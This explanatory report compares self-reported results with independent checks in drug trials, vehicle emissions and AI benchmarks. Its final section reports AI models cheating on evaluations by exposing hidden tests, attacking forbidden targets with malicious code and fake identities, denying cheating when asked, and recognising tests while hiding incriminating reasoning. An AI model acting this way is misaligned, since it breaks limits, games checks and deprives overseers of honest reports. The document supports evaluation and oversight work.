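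It is reassuring that all ten trials held up, but ten is too few to estimate the error rate precisely. If one in four of the trials that sponsors were willing to share had a wrong conclusion, there would still be about a 6 per cent chance that ten of them would all hold up.

The 2022 article counted the other 52 trials as not reproducible. That fairly describes what an outsider can do, but it doesn't mean the trials' conclusions were wrong. In a conference abstract on the same work, *Data Sharing and Reanalysis for Main Studies Assessed by the European Medicines Agency*, the researchers wrote more carefully that they could not assess these trials.

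### Study 329

The best-known academic reanalysis reversed the published finding of Study 329. The trial gave 275 adolescents with major depression the antidepressant paroxetine, an older drug called imipramine or a placebo for eight weeks. The 2001 article on the trial concluded that paroxetine was generally well tolerated and effective.

In 2015 Le Noury and colleagues published *Restoring Study 329*, which followed the trial's original protocol and used patient-level data and records from the manufacturer, GlaxoSmithKline. On the protocol's main depression scale, scores fell by 10.7 points with paroxetine, 9.0 with imipramine and 9.1 with placebo, differences that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.20). Neither drug did better than placebo on any outcome the protocol specified. The reanalysis also found more suicidal thoughts and behaviour among patients on paroxetine.

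The two articles disagreed on effectiveness mainly because they counted different outcomes. The 2001 article drew its positive conclusion from measures that the protocol had not named. The original authors replied that they had not misreported the trial. They said they had added those measures before anyone knew which patients had received which treatment, and that the article met the research standards of its time.

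If they did choose the measures before unblinding, they could not have picked them based on the results. But the trial still failed on the outcomes it was designed to test, and success on some of several added measures is much weaker evidence. The reply is less convincing about harms. Readers of the 2001 article could not count the suicidal events themselves, whereas Le Noury and colleagues could check patients' records. Their count also involved judgement, since someone has to decide whether a doctor's note describes a suicidal act.

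### Which sponsors agree to share

Researchers chose to reanalyse Study 329 partly because it had been under suspicion long before 2015. Siebert and colleagues looked at 88 publications that had used data from three large sharing platforms, which together held about 8,000 trials. Only three were reanalyses. One was of Study 329, another suggested that the original report had overestimated a treatment's effect, and the third confirmed the original result. Two of the three disagreed with the original report, but that is a poor guide to trials in general because people tend to reanalyse the ones they doubt.

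The ten trials in the random sample may be biased the other way, because a sponsor that knows its analysis is fragile has more reason to refuse to share its data than one with a solid result. The table gives two hypothetical scenarios for the 62 trials, both consistent with what Siebert and colleagues found.

| | Every trial is sound | 12 trials have a wrong conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Sound trials | 62 | 50 |
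| Share of sound trials whose sponsors agree | 16% | 20% |
| Share of flawed trials whose sponsors agree | – | 0% |
| Trials shared | 10 | 10 |
| Conclusions that hold | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The reanalyses do not distinguish between these accounts. If nothing is known about the 52 missing trials, the share of all 62 with sound conclusions could be anywhere from 16 to 100 per cent.

Companies also refuse for ordinary reasons, such as patients' privacy or the cost of preparing old files. Of the 52 sponsors that didn't share data, 48 answered the request, so most weren't ignoring it. Sharing is also so rare that a refusal reveals little about any one company. In an earlier audit of 61 industry trials in leading medical journals, researchers could obtain data for only nine, although drug industry associations had committed to responsible sharing in 2013.

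The EMA's pilot has the same weakness, because all thirteen applications came from companies that agreed to take part. Access to AI developers' evaluation records has it too, because developers mostly grant that access voluntarily.

Compulsory sharing would remove the bias even if it covered only a few trials. In the table's second account, the ten trials whose data sponsors shared voluntarily include none of the 12 flawed ones. If a regulator instead drew ten of the 62 trials at random and required their sponsors to hand over the data, it would have about a 90 per cent chance of getting at least one flawed trial.

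## The record of penalties for misreporting

A retest or reanalysis can show that a company's figures are wrong. Whether that discourages the next false report depends on what the company and its managers lose as a result, and how soon.

### Legal routes against vehicle makers

EPA's *Volkswagen Clean Air Act Civil Settlement* explains that an American certificate covers only vehicles that match the design in the maker's application in all material respects. A car with hidden software does not match, so each sale is a separate offence, and the government does not have to prove that anyone meant to cheat. When the EPA accused Volkswagen in September 2015, the maximum civil penalty was $37,500 a vehicle, or $22 billion for about 590,000 cars. Volkswagen eventually paid $1.45 billion, less than 7 per cent of the maximum, so the figure per vehicle is better read as a starting point for bargaining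 than as a forecast.

A settlement can also require the company to deal with the cars it sold. Volkswagen had to buy back or modify at least 85 per cent of its two-litre diesels by June 2019 and pay $85 million for each percentage point it fell short. Owners could sell their cars back at their value on 17 September 2015, the day before the accusation became public. Those who kept their cars could have them modified, which cut NOx from most cars by 80 to 90 per cent. After a cut of that size, a car that had emitted 20 times the limit would still emit two to four times the limit.

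Criminal charges require proof of what people knew. The Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* lists three felonies: conspiring to defraud the government and customers and to violate the Clean Air Act, obstructing justice by destroying documents, and importing cars using false statements. The steps taken to hide the original offence gave prosecutors more to charge. According to the court filings, engineers told two managers about the software in 2012, after hardware began to fail, and both encouraged more concealment. In 2014 the company added the steering-wheel check and sent it to cars already on the road, telling regulators the update would improve durability and emissions.

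### Legal routes against drug companies and investigators

Prosecutors of drug companies also use the general laws on fraud and false statements. They can bring civil cases under the False Claims Act as well, because government health programmes pay for many prescriptions. A company whose falsehood causes those programmes to pay can owe up to three times the loss, and an insider who brings the case receives a share of the money recovered.

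The FDA has three sanctions of its own:

- Under the Application Integrity Policy, which it adopted in 1991 after a scandal over bribes and false data among generic drug makers, the FDA stops reviewing a company's pending applications if it finds a pattern of untrue statements. Reviews resume once the company has shown which data are reliable, usually with the help of an outside auditor.
- Disqualification bars a clinical investigator who has repeatedly or deliberately broken the rules, or submitted false information, from testing experimental products. The FDA then checks whether the trials still support approval without that investigator's patients.
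- Debarment, which Congress introduced in 1992, permanently bars a person with a felony conviction related to a drug's development or approval from working for a company that has a drug application. Sponsors must certify that they have not used anyone on the list.

The Application Integrity Policy works much like the threat to withhold Volkswagen's 2016 certificates. The company faces delay until it can show that its data are sound, and the FDA can act without waiting for a conviction.

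### What the vehicle makers paid

The table lists fines, refunds and repair bills separately, though newspapers often add them into one figure. The payments to owners come largely from private class actions that ran alongside the government's cases.

| Maker and year of settlement | Vehicles or engines | Fines and penalties | Payments to owners | Repairs and clean-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven heavy-duty diesel makers, 1998 | 1.3 million | $83.4m civil | None | About $850m on engines, $110m on environmental projects |
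| Volkswagen, 2016–17 | 590,000 | $2.8bn criminal, $1.5bn civil | Up to $10.03bn in buybacks and compensation for two-litre cars | $2.9bn clean-up fund, $2bn for electric-car charging and promotion |
| Fiat Chrysler, 2019 and 2022 | About 100,000 | $305m civil, $96m criminal fine, $204m forfeiture | About $280m | Up to $185m for the recall |
| Daimler, 2020 | About 250,000 | About $945m civil | About $700m | About $546m |
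| Cummins, 2024 | 960,000 | $1.675bn civil | None in this settlement | Over $325m |
| Hino, 2025 | Over 105,000 | $522m criminal fine, plus civil penalties and forfeiture | About $240m | Recall and emission offsets |

The Justice Department valued Hino's criminal and civil settlements together at more than $1.6 billion. Volkswagen paid $603 million to more than 40 state attorneys general to settle consumer protection claims, according to Connecticut Public (2016).

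AP's *Volkswagen pleads guilty to evading U.S. pollution rules* put the amount Volkswagen owed in the United States at about $21 billion. Fines made up only about a fifth of that, and most of the rest went on the cars, including buybacks. A buyback hurts the company as much as a fine of the same net cost, but it also compensates customers, and the company could recover some of the money by repairing and reselling some of the cars. The full amount matters to a carmaker deciding whether to cheat, but only the fines should be used to compare how severely governments punish.

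The 1998 settlements over heavy diesel engines set the earlier standard. The EPA alleged that the engines passed the official test and then turned their emission controls off. State air officials had complained about this in a January 1998 letter, and the EPA responded by issuing only temporary certificates, according to Transport Topics' *'98 Year in Review*. The companies held 95 per cent of the American market for heavy diesels (Reno, 1998, *PREPARED REMARKS OF ATTORNEY GENERAL JANET RENO*), so refusing certificates outright would have nearly stopped the sale of new trucks.

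The fines came to about $64 an engine, or roughly $120 in 2024 dollars. The makers denied wrongdoing. They agreed to sell cleaner engines 15 months earlier than planned, but Transport Topics' *EPA Fines Diesel Engine Makers* reported that they did not have to recall the old ones. They had to fix an engine only when they rebuilt it, so many trucks would have gone on polluting for years.

In fines alone, Cummins paid about $1,745 per engine in 2024 and Volkswagen paid about $7,300 per car. Prosecutors charged Volkswagen, Fiat Chrysler and Hino with crimes, but not Daimler or Cummins. DieselNet reports that 630,000 of the Cummins engines allegedly had defeat devices and another 330,000 allegedly had undisclosed emission control devices. Cummins said it had seen no evidence of bad faith and admitted no wrongdoing. Civil settlements often include no admission of wrongdoing, so part of the record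 consists of allegations that no court tested.

Hino's offence was cruder than the others. The Justice Department said that in applications from 2010 to 2019, Hino's engineers altered test results, ran tests improperly and invented figures for tests they had not run. Retests are supposed to deter invented figures, but Hino's misreporting went on for nine years.

### What the drug companies paid

| Company and year | Misreporting | Criminal penalties | Civil payments |
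|---|---|---|---|
| Ranbaxy, 2013 | False statements to the FDA about stability tests; sale of substandard drugs | $130m fine, $20m forfeiture | $350m |
| GlaxoSmithKline, 2012 | Failure to report safety data on the diabetes drug Avandia; unlawful promotion of other drugs | $1bn, of which $243m for the Avandia data | $2bn |
| AveXis (Novartis), 2019–20 | Manipulated animal data in an approved application | None | None |

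Ranbaxy, an Indian maker of generic drugs, had to test stored batches at set intervals to show that they did not degrade. It ran some of these tests weeks or months late, ran others days apart when they should have been months apart, and gave the FDA false dates. In 2009 the agency applied the Application Integrity Policy to one of Ranbaxy's Indian plants. The policy covered only that plant's data, and in 2011 the company still won approval to use a New Jersey factory to make the first American generic of Lipitor, a very profitable cholesterol drug.

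Only about 8 per cent of GlaxoSmithKline's $3 billion settlement was the fine for withholding the Avandia data, so the total is a poor measure of the penalty for misreporting. Most of the rest concerned how the company promoted and priced its drugs, though promotion and misreporting overlapped. Prosecutors cited a misleading journal article about paroxetine in adolescents, the 2001 report of Study 329. The three main drugs in the case had about $28 billion in sales over the years it covered. Not all of that was profit, and many of the prescriptions were proper, but a settlement of about a tenth of sales, paid years later, may not have made the conduct unprofitable.

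AveXis, which Novartis owned, did not tell the FDA about manipulated data until after its drug was approved, and it kept the approval without being penalized. The drug was Zolgensma, a gene therapy for a fatal muscle disease in infants. AveXis learned in March 2019, while its application was pending, that someone had manipulated data from a mouse test used to compare versions of the product. The FDA approved the drug in May, and AveXis told the agency only at the end of June. The FDA said publicly that it might seek civil or criminal penalties, but it closed the matter in 2020 without any. The agency had some reason for restraint, because the false data did not come from the human trials and the agency still believed that the drug worked.

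Investigators at trial sites have fared worse. An Alabama doctor who had enrolled about 400 patients in a trial of the antibiotic Ketek, many of them fictitious or ineligible, was sentenced to 57 months in prison in 2004. Her site was the largest in the trial, and FDA inspectors tend to choose large sites.

### Who went to prison

American courts sentenced two Volkswagen employees to prison. James Liang, an engineer who cooperated with prosecutors, received 40 months in 2017. Oliver Schmidt, the compliance manager who had asked a colleague whether the company would be honest, received seven years. The FBI had arrested him in Miami during a visit to the United States. When prosecutors announced charges against him and five others in January 2017, they believed the others were in Germany, which does not extradite its citizens to countries outside the EU. Prosecutors charged the former chief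 executive, Martin Winterkorn, in 2018, and he also stayed in Germany.

German courts have been slower. The first person they convicted was Rupert Stadler, the former head of Volkswagen's Audi brand, who received a suspended sentence of a year and nine months and had to pay €1.1 million. That judgment is final, according to AWP's *Dritter Prozess im VW-Dieselskandal mit fünf Angeklagten*. In May 2025 a court in Braunschweig convicted four former managers of fraud after a trial that lasted nearly four years and included 175 days of hearings. Bloomberg Law's *Four Ex-VW Managers Convicted in Germany Over Diesel Scandal* (2025) reports that Jens Hadler, the former head of diesel engine development, was sentenced to four and a half years, and Hanno Jelden, a former top engineer, to two years and seven months.

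The other two received suspended sentences. The most senior of the four, a former member of the Volkswagen brand's board, received the shortest sentence, one year and three months. The other received one year and ten months. He had been the first Volkswagen employee to admit the fraud to American authorities, according to dpa-AFX's *Urteil zur Dieselaffäre* (2025). The men have appealed, so the verdicts are not final.

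More than eleven years after the VW diesel scandal broke, the court opened the last of its large diesel trials, against six former managers and employees. dpa-AFX's *Noch ein VW-Dieselprozess* reports that hearings may run until December 2028. The charges date from 2021 and concern conduct that began in 2006. The two defence lawyers who made opening statements rejected the charges and criticised the delay.

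Several things have kept the most senior people out of prison. American prosecutors could not reach those who stayed in Germany. The Braunschweig judge said the work was divided among many people in a strict hierarchy, which makes it hard to prove what any one manager knew. He also said that some people with key roles faced no charges, that witnesses had deliberately given false or vague testimony, and that certain other cases had been dropped in exchange for payments, which his chamber would probably not have done. Prosecutors are now pursuing more than 30 people over alleged false testimony.

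Defendants also benefit from delay. Winterkorn resigned days after the scandal broke and denies responsibility. Prosecutors alleged that he knew of the illegal software by May 2014 (Connor, 2025, *4 ex-VW managers guilty of fraud over diesel test scandal*). The court separated his case from the main trial in 2021 because of his health and has since provisionally discontinued it because he is unfit to stand trial. The allegation remains unproven, and a court may never rule on it.

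American drug law removes one of these obstacles. Under a 1975 Supreme Court ruling, prosecutors can convict a responsible executive of a misdemeanour over substandard drugs without proving that he knew about them. Even so, they charged no individual in the Ranbaxy case.

### Insiders and self-reporting

Ranbaxy's case began with Dinesh Thakur, a former manager who contacted the FDA in 2005. Ranbaxy pleaded guilty eight years later, and Thakur received about $48.6 million. A reanalysis of the application could hardly have exposed the false test dates, because the figures looked normal and only people at the plant knew when the tests were done.

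Insiders at car makers have less to gain from reporting fraud. Private drivers buy most cars, so the False Claims Act seldom applies, and an engineer who confesses may face prosecution, as the Braunschweig verdict showed. Volkswagen's settlement required it to separate the staff who test cars from those who design them and to set up an internal whistleblower system, which helps only if the people who receive the reports are not part of the scheme.

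Companies sometimes report themselves. Cummins announced a review of its pickup engines in 2019 and then worked with regulators for more than four years, according to Equipment World's *Cummins to Pay Highest-Ever Clean Air Fine for Ram Pickup Engines*. The EPA and CARB had already been discussing the certification of its 2019 engines with the company, so the announcement was not entirely unprompted. Large penalties can discourage such disclosure. A manager who discovers an old defeat device must choose between a sure settlement now and the chance of a somewhat larger one later. Unless disclosure substantially reduces the penalty, concealment may look cheaper, as it evidently did to Volkswagen's managers in 2012 and 2014.

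### Whether the penalties deter

Truckinginfo's *Engine Manufacturers to Pay $83.4 Million in EPA Fines* gives $25 million as the highest fine any company paid in 1998, so Cummins settled for no more than that. The pickup engines in its 2024 case date from model year 2013 onwards. Volkswagen was also a repeat offender, having settled the case over its undisclosed devices of 1973 for $120,000, or less than $5 a car.

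These two cases suggest that a settlement the size of the 1998 one does not deter cheating for long, though they involve only two companies, and nobody knows what the others would have done without the earlier penalties. Volkswagen's engineers chose to cheat in 2006, when that settlement was the largest precedent. The settlement's full cost, including engine improvements and environmental projects, was about $800 an engine. If cheating was worth $2,000 a car, a figure chosen only for illustration, a similar penalty would have left Volkswagen ahead even if detection had been certain.

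Suppose instead that its managers had foreseen the real bill of about $20 billion, due in ten years. At an interest rate of 8 per cent, that equals about $9.3 billion at the time of the decision. The gain on 590,000 cars at $2,000 each is about $1.2 billion. Cheating is profitable when the chance of detection times the penalty is less than the gain. It would therefore still have been profitable if the managers had put the chance of detection below about 13 per cent, and the software was supposed to make it close to zero.

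Volkswagen's penalties came too late to deter much of the conduct in the table. Most of the Fiat Chrysler, Daimler and Cummins vehicles were already on sale or in development when Volkswagen pleaded guilty. Hino is the exception, because it kept submitting false applications for about two years after the plea. Fiat Chrysler received its criminal sentence in 2022, for vehicles of model years 2014 to 2016. An engineer has little personal reason to fear a penalty that comes so long after the decision and falls on the company.

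The table cannot show how common cheating is, since it includes only cases that someone discovered and a government chose to pursue. Nearly all the vehicle cases involve diesels, which investigators searched hardest after 2015. The increase in cases in the years that followed is at least as likely to reflect closer investigation as more cheating. To measure the actual rate, a regulator would have to test a random sample of models with a method that makers can't anticipate, as the backcheckers in Gujarat did with polluting plants.

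### The end of criminal cases over tampering in 2026

The number of enforcement cases can change sharply for reasons unrelated to cheating. On 21 January 2026 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors to stop bringing criminal charges over "defeat devices" sold for diesel vehicles already on the road, and to drop pending cases. CBS News' *Justice Dept. kills cases cracking down on auto emissions cheating* reports that the order could affect more than a dozen prosecutions and over 20 investigations. The EPA's head of enforcement also told staff to stop criminal work on software tampering. The number of such cases will fall to almost nothing, regardless of how much tampering occurs.

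DieselNet's *US DOJ will no longer pursue criminal charges* (2026) defines tampering as changing the hardware or software of a vehicle in use in a way that impairs its emission controls. Owners pay shops to do it for more power or lower fuel bills. A 2020 EPA study estimated that emission controls had been removed from about 550,000 diesel pickups over a decade, nearly as many vehicles as Volkswagen sold in the United States with its defeat-device software.

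The dispute is over a provision of the Clean Air Act that makes it a crime to tamper with a monitoring device the law requires. Prosecutors had counted a truck's on-board diagnostic system as such a device. Defence lawyers in a case before a federal appeals court argued that the Act does not require anyone to maintain that system after sale, so tampering with it is only a civil offence. The EPA's career lawyers disagreed in an internal memo, arguing that Congress wanted vehicles to stay clean in everyday use. Savage (2025), testifying to a congressional committee, had objected that the prosecutors' reading reversed decades-old EPA guidance and would make it a felony to keep driving with the check-engine light on.

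The policy leaves civil penalties in place, and most enforcement was already civil. From 2020 to 2023 the EPA finished 189 cases over aftermarket defeat devices, of which 17 were criminal, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Curbs Criminal Prosecutions for Motor Vehicle Tampering* (2026). The criminal cases led to 54 months of prison in total, an average of about three months per case. Because the limitation period is five years, a later administration could still prosecute conduct from 2026.

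A pardon is harder to reverse. *Trump pardons 11 people, including several for Clean Air Act violations* (Treene and Maher, 2026) describes a set of pardons in July 2026, and *Enforcement rollback, Trump pardons for diesel 'defeat devices' raise pollution concern* (Reichley, 2026) reports nine for emissions crimes. One went to a man whose business had taken in $4.3 million over two years by remotely disabling trucks' monitoring software. He had been sentenced to four months in prison and fined $25,000, which was less than 1 per cent of that revenue. Prison was the part of the penalty that mattered for a business like that, and the new policy removes it.

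The order does not cover a maker that lies to get a certificate. Volkswagen's convictions rested on conspiracy, obstruction and false statements, none of which depends on whether a diagnostic system is a monitoring device. Jacobs (2026) points out in *Feds Won’t Pursue Criminal Charges Against Tuners for OBDII Tampering Anymore* that a civil penalty like the one Cummins paid would also still apply. Makers could still read the change as a sign of how much the government cares about emissions generally. The National Law Review notes that Justice Department staff cuts and fewer EPA referrals may already have reduced civil court cases in 2025, but says it is too early to see a trend.

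### Paying openly to miss a standard

American law also lets some manufacturers legally exceed a standard if they pay a penalty. The maker of a heavy-duty engine can admit that the engine exceeds an emissions limit, up to a ceiling, and pay a "nonconformance penalty" on each one it sells. The penalty rises with the size of the excess and over time. It is meant to cost about as much as compliance would have, so that competitors who met the standard are not at a disadvantage.

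Navistar, a truck maker, relied on this in 2012 because its engines could not meet the NOx limit. The EPA set an interim fee of up to $1,919 an engine. Competitors who had spent heavily to comply sued, and a federal appeals court struck the rule down because the agency had skipped public consultation. The EPA then set a maximum of $3,775, but the court rejected that rule too in 2013. Both maximums were far higher than the $64 an engine that makers had paid in fines for alleged cheating in 1998, although the later standard was much stricter and the figures are not adjusted for 14 years of inflation.

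The option also reduces what a maker gains by lying. If it can lawfully sell a dirty engine for a fee of $4,000, a false report saves it at most about $4,000. With a one-in-five chance of detection, a fine of $20,000 an engine would be enough to deter it. Without the option, a maker that cannot meet the limit loses the sale if it tells the truth. Volkswagen was in that position in 2006, because its engineers believed they could not build a diesel that met the American limit and still attracted enough buyers.

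Letting makers pay a fee instead of meeting an emissions limit leads to dirtier air, and a fee set too low rewards makers that did not try to comply. The EPA's July 2026 proposal to allow such payments in place of meeting the 2027 truck limits carries that risk. The EPA would also still need to retest engines, because a maker that understates its excess emissions pays less for each engine.

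## AI developers' reported results against independent tests

Outsiders can retest a public AI model far more easily than a car or a drug, because they need only an account and money for computing. Their scores often differ from the developer's. In the best-documented cases, the scores differ mainly because the two sides ran the test differently, and few cases show that anyone reported a false number.

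### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games from ARC Prize, a non-profit foundation. A model must work out each game's rules and goal by playing, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with human testers. In September 2026 the foundation ran OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, in two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every developer, and in it the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own memory features, which keep the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarise long conversations.

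ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best scores were 62.7 per cent in the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent in the Provider Adapter. The Provider Adapter run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the Standard run. Depending on how much the model was set to reason, its score ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent in the Standard harness, but it never fell below 96.7 per cent in the Provider Adapter, even with reasoning switched off.

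Two months earlier, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI had complained that the official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out the game again each turn. When OpenAI changed both features, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent on the public games and produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48 per cent.

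The Standard harness compares models under identical conditions, as a fixed laboratory cycle compares cars, while the Provider Adapter gives a better idea of what customers can get from the product. ARC Prize now publishes Astra's scores from both, but comparing a score from one with a score from the other is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how the press, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter to Sol's 7.8 per cent in the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the Standard harness, still eight times Sol's result.

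Anyone can build a harness, so third parties can also report very high scores. Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI agents, reported 99.95 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, whose official score was 30.16 per cent. The higher score is the vendor's own claim, and a team that builds a harness while playing the same games may fit the harness to those games.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

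METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, ran the whole test of Sol itself but could not settle on a single figure for the model's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model succeeds at half the time. METR estimates it by giving the model software tasks of known length, recording which ones it completes, and fitting a curve to the results.

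Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in that harness. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to score it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR had to decide how to count such attempts.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
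|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

How testers count cheating can change a model's estimated time horizon. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks of the same length, solves four honestly, cheats on three and fails three. Its success rate is 40 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 57 per cent if the tester excludes those attempts, and 70 per cent if cheating counts as success. Because the horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds 50 per cent of the time, the estimate is shorter than these tasks under the first rule and longer under the other two.

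If METR keeps to its usual rule of counting cheating as failure, as an FDA reviewer would keep to a trial's plan for dropouts, it estimates the model's time horizon at 11.3 hours. METR would not rely on that estimate, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. METR also has few long tasks, with only five of its 228 taking a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder. METR had estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with an interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

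METR still concluded that Sol did not reach the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. This outside judgement relied partly on the general trend in AI abilities and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI itself had shared.

### A case in which outsiders agreed

OpenAI classed Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cyberattacks. It defines this level as the ability to find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Two outside testers got results consistent with this classification.

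Irregular, a security company, tests models on real software with no planted flaws. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra did better than Sol on easy, medium and hard challenges, and exploited several previously unknown flaws that Sol had not found. Most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved, and neither model solved any in the top category.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy with strong security and no planted route for an attacker. A model starts without login details and must gain administrative control of the research department's systems. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run it completed and that Sol, an older model, failed every time. A model with a 75 per cent success rate would match Astra's 12 successes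 in 12 attempts only about 3 per cent of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. A mistake in the router settings also let the models reach internal services from the start, which made the network easier to attack than AISI intended. If Sol had the same access, the mistake doesn't explain why only the newer models succeeded. The tests support OpenAI's claim of a large increase in ability, but they are weaker evidence of how the models would perform against real organisations with security teams.

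### Different products, different tasks and plain mistakes

Developers have sometimes published a score for a model that customers could not use. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its unreleased model o3 had solved over 25 per cent of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, tested the released o3 in April 2025 and measured about 10 per cent. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger harness, more computing power or a different set of problems. OpenAI had also tested a different version of o3 from the one it released.

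The same month, Meta advertised that its Llama 4 Maverick model ranked second on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Meta had entered an "experimental" version tuned for conversation, and the version it released ranked 32nd. The entry resembled the carefully prepared prototype that a car maker sends for certification. Meta had disclosed the "experimental" label, but the site's operators said it should have made the difference between the versions clearer.

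The choice of tasks explains a larger gap for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested it in April 2026, according to CAISI's parent agency, NIST. The model did better on the evaluations DeepSeek reported than on CAISI's, according to a copy of CAISI's findings in Hacker News' *Caisi states open models lag behind the American frontier*. Live in the Future, a commentary site, puts the model about two months behind the best American models on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose and eight months behind on CAISI's, some of which DeepSeek could not have trained on.

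The site's conclusion that self-reporting inflates results fourfold doesn't follow, because it divides eight months by two, and those figures come from different sets of tasks. CAISI also chose its tasks, and it has an interest in the results, since the government's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models and assess the state of competition, according to NIST. But DeepSeek's selection was more flattering to its model, as one would expect when a developer picks its own tests.

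Developers and outside testers also make mistakes. OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a set of health questions 19 days after publishing them because it had set up the test wrongly. AISI, an outside tester, made the router error.

| Case | Developer's figure | Outside figure | Main cause of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3 | 99.9% in OpenAI's announcement | 62.7% in the Standard harness | Harness |
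| GPT-5.6 Sol, ARC-AGI-3 public games | 38.3% | 13.3% in the official harness | Harness |
| o3, FrontierMath | Over 25% | About 10% | Model version, and probably budget or problem set |
| Llama 4 Maverick, LMArena | 2nd place | 32nd place | Model version |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 2 months behind | About 8 months behind | Task set |
| GPT-6 Astra, attacks on forbidden targets | 0% | 12% or 29.2% | Task set, with selective reporting in the announcement |

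### What government testers added

OpenAI and AISI reached opposite conclusions about whether Astra keeps to its instructions better than Sol. OpenAI gave each model very hard hacking problems and planted a second, forbidden target nearby. In its launch announcement, OpenAI said that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time and Astra never did.

AISI also tested this tendency in a simulated hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be open by accident. Another AI model simulated every response, so no attack could reach a real system. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12 per cent), including by writing malicious code for open-source projects and creating fake identities to deceive their developers. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet,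 Astra attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs.

AISI's own report later in September gave higher rates. Astra completed an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, Sol in 6.3 per cent and the older GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The two sets of runs may have used different versions of the scenario. Either way, the result contradicts the impression that Astra never goes out of bounds. AISI's comparison also shows Astra doing worse than Sol, the reverse of OpenAI's.

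OpenAI published AISI's results in the system card, but Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that the launch announcement, which many more people probably read, left them out. OpenAI also warns in the card that a zero in its own test doesn't show that Astra would respect every boundary.

AISI has also checked whether high scores came from cheating. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that AISI searched records of its hacking tests for rule-breaking and found that every model it examined had tried to cheat. The rates ranged from 7.8 per cent of runs for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder. The models often failed to admit it when asked. AISI's staff read the records by hand before publishing scores, which a tester rushing to meet a launch date may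 not have time to do.

Looking up newer versions of the code during a test can have little effect on a model's score. NIST reports that CAISI searched results from SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, for models that had done this. Only o3 had succeeded that way, on 2 of 498 tasks, which added at most 0.4 percentage points to its score.

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models, according to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. New agreements with three companies allow it to test models before and after release. If CAISI doesn't publish a result, the developer may still fix any problem the test revealed, but readers of the system card cannot tell whether CAISI's figures matched the developer's.

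### When a model recognises the test

Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect emissions tests, but an AI model can learn to recognize tests without anyone designing it to. Its training data may include descriptions of AI tests, and a simulated company network often contains details that a real one would not. Testers look for signs that a model has recognized a test in its chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem.

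To measure how often its models show awareness of being tested, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to AI agents. Astra's reasoning showed this awareness in 9.6 per cent of the replays, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol and 0.76 per cent when the tasks were first carried out. Astra also triggered 53 per cent fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. The reduction was about 57 per cent in tasks where neither model had mentioned a test, so Astra's better behaviour was not limited to cases where it mentioned one.

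A model can recognise a test without any sign of this in its chain of thought. OpenAI found that Astra's chain of thought is shorter than Sol's, leaves out more incriminating evidence, and is easier for the model to control. Apollo Research, an outside tester that had three days to test Astra, found signs that the model recognised it was being tested in 41 to 51 per cent of runs, depending on the reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model either way.

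The comparison with a defeat device therefore holds for measurement but not for blame. As with Volkswagen's cars, repeating a test that the model recognises won't show how it behaves elsewhere. But investigators can't trace a model's test recognition to a line of code that an engineer wrote, and the developer may be the one reporting it.

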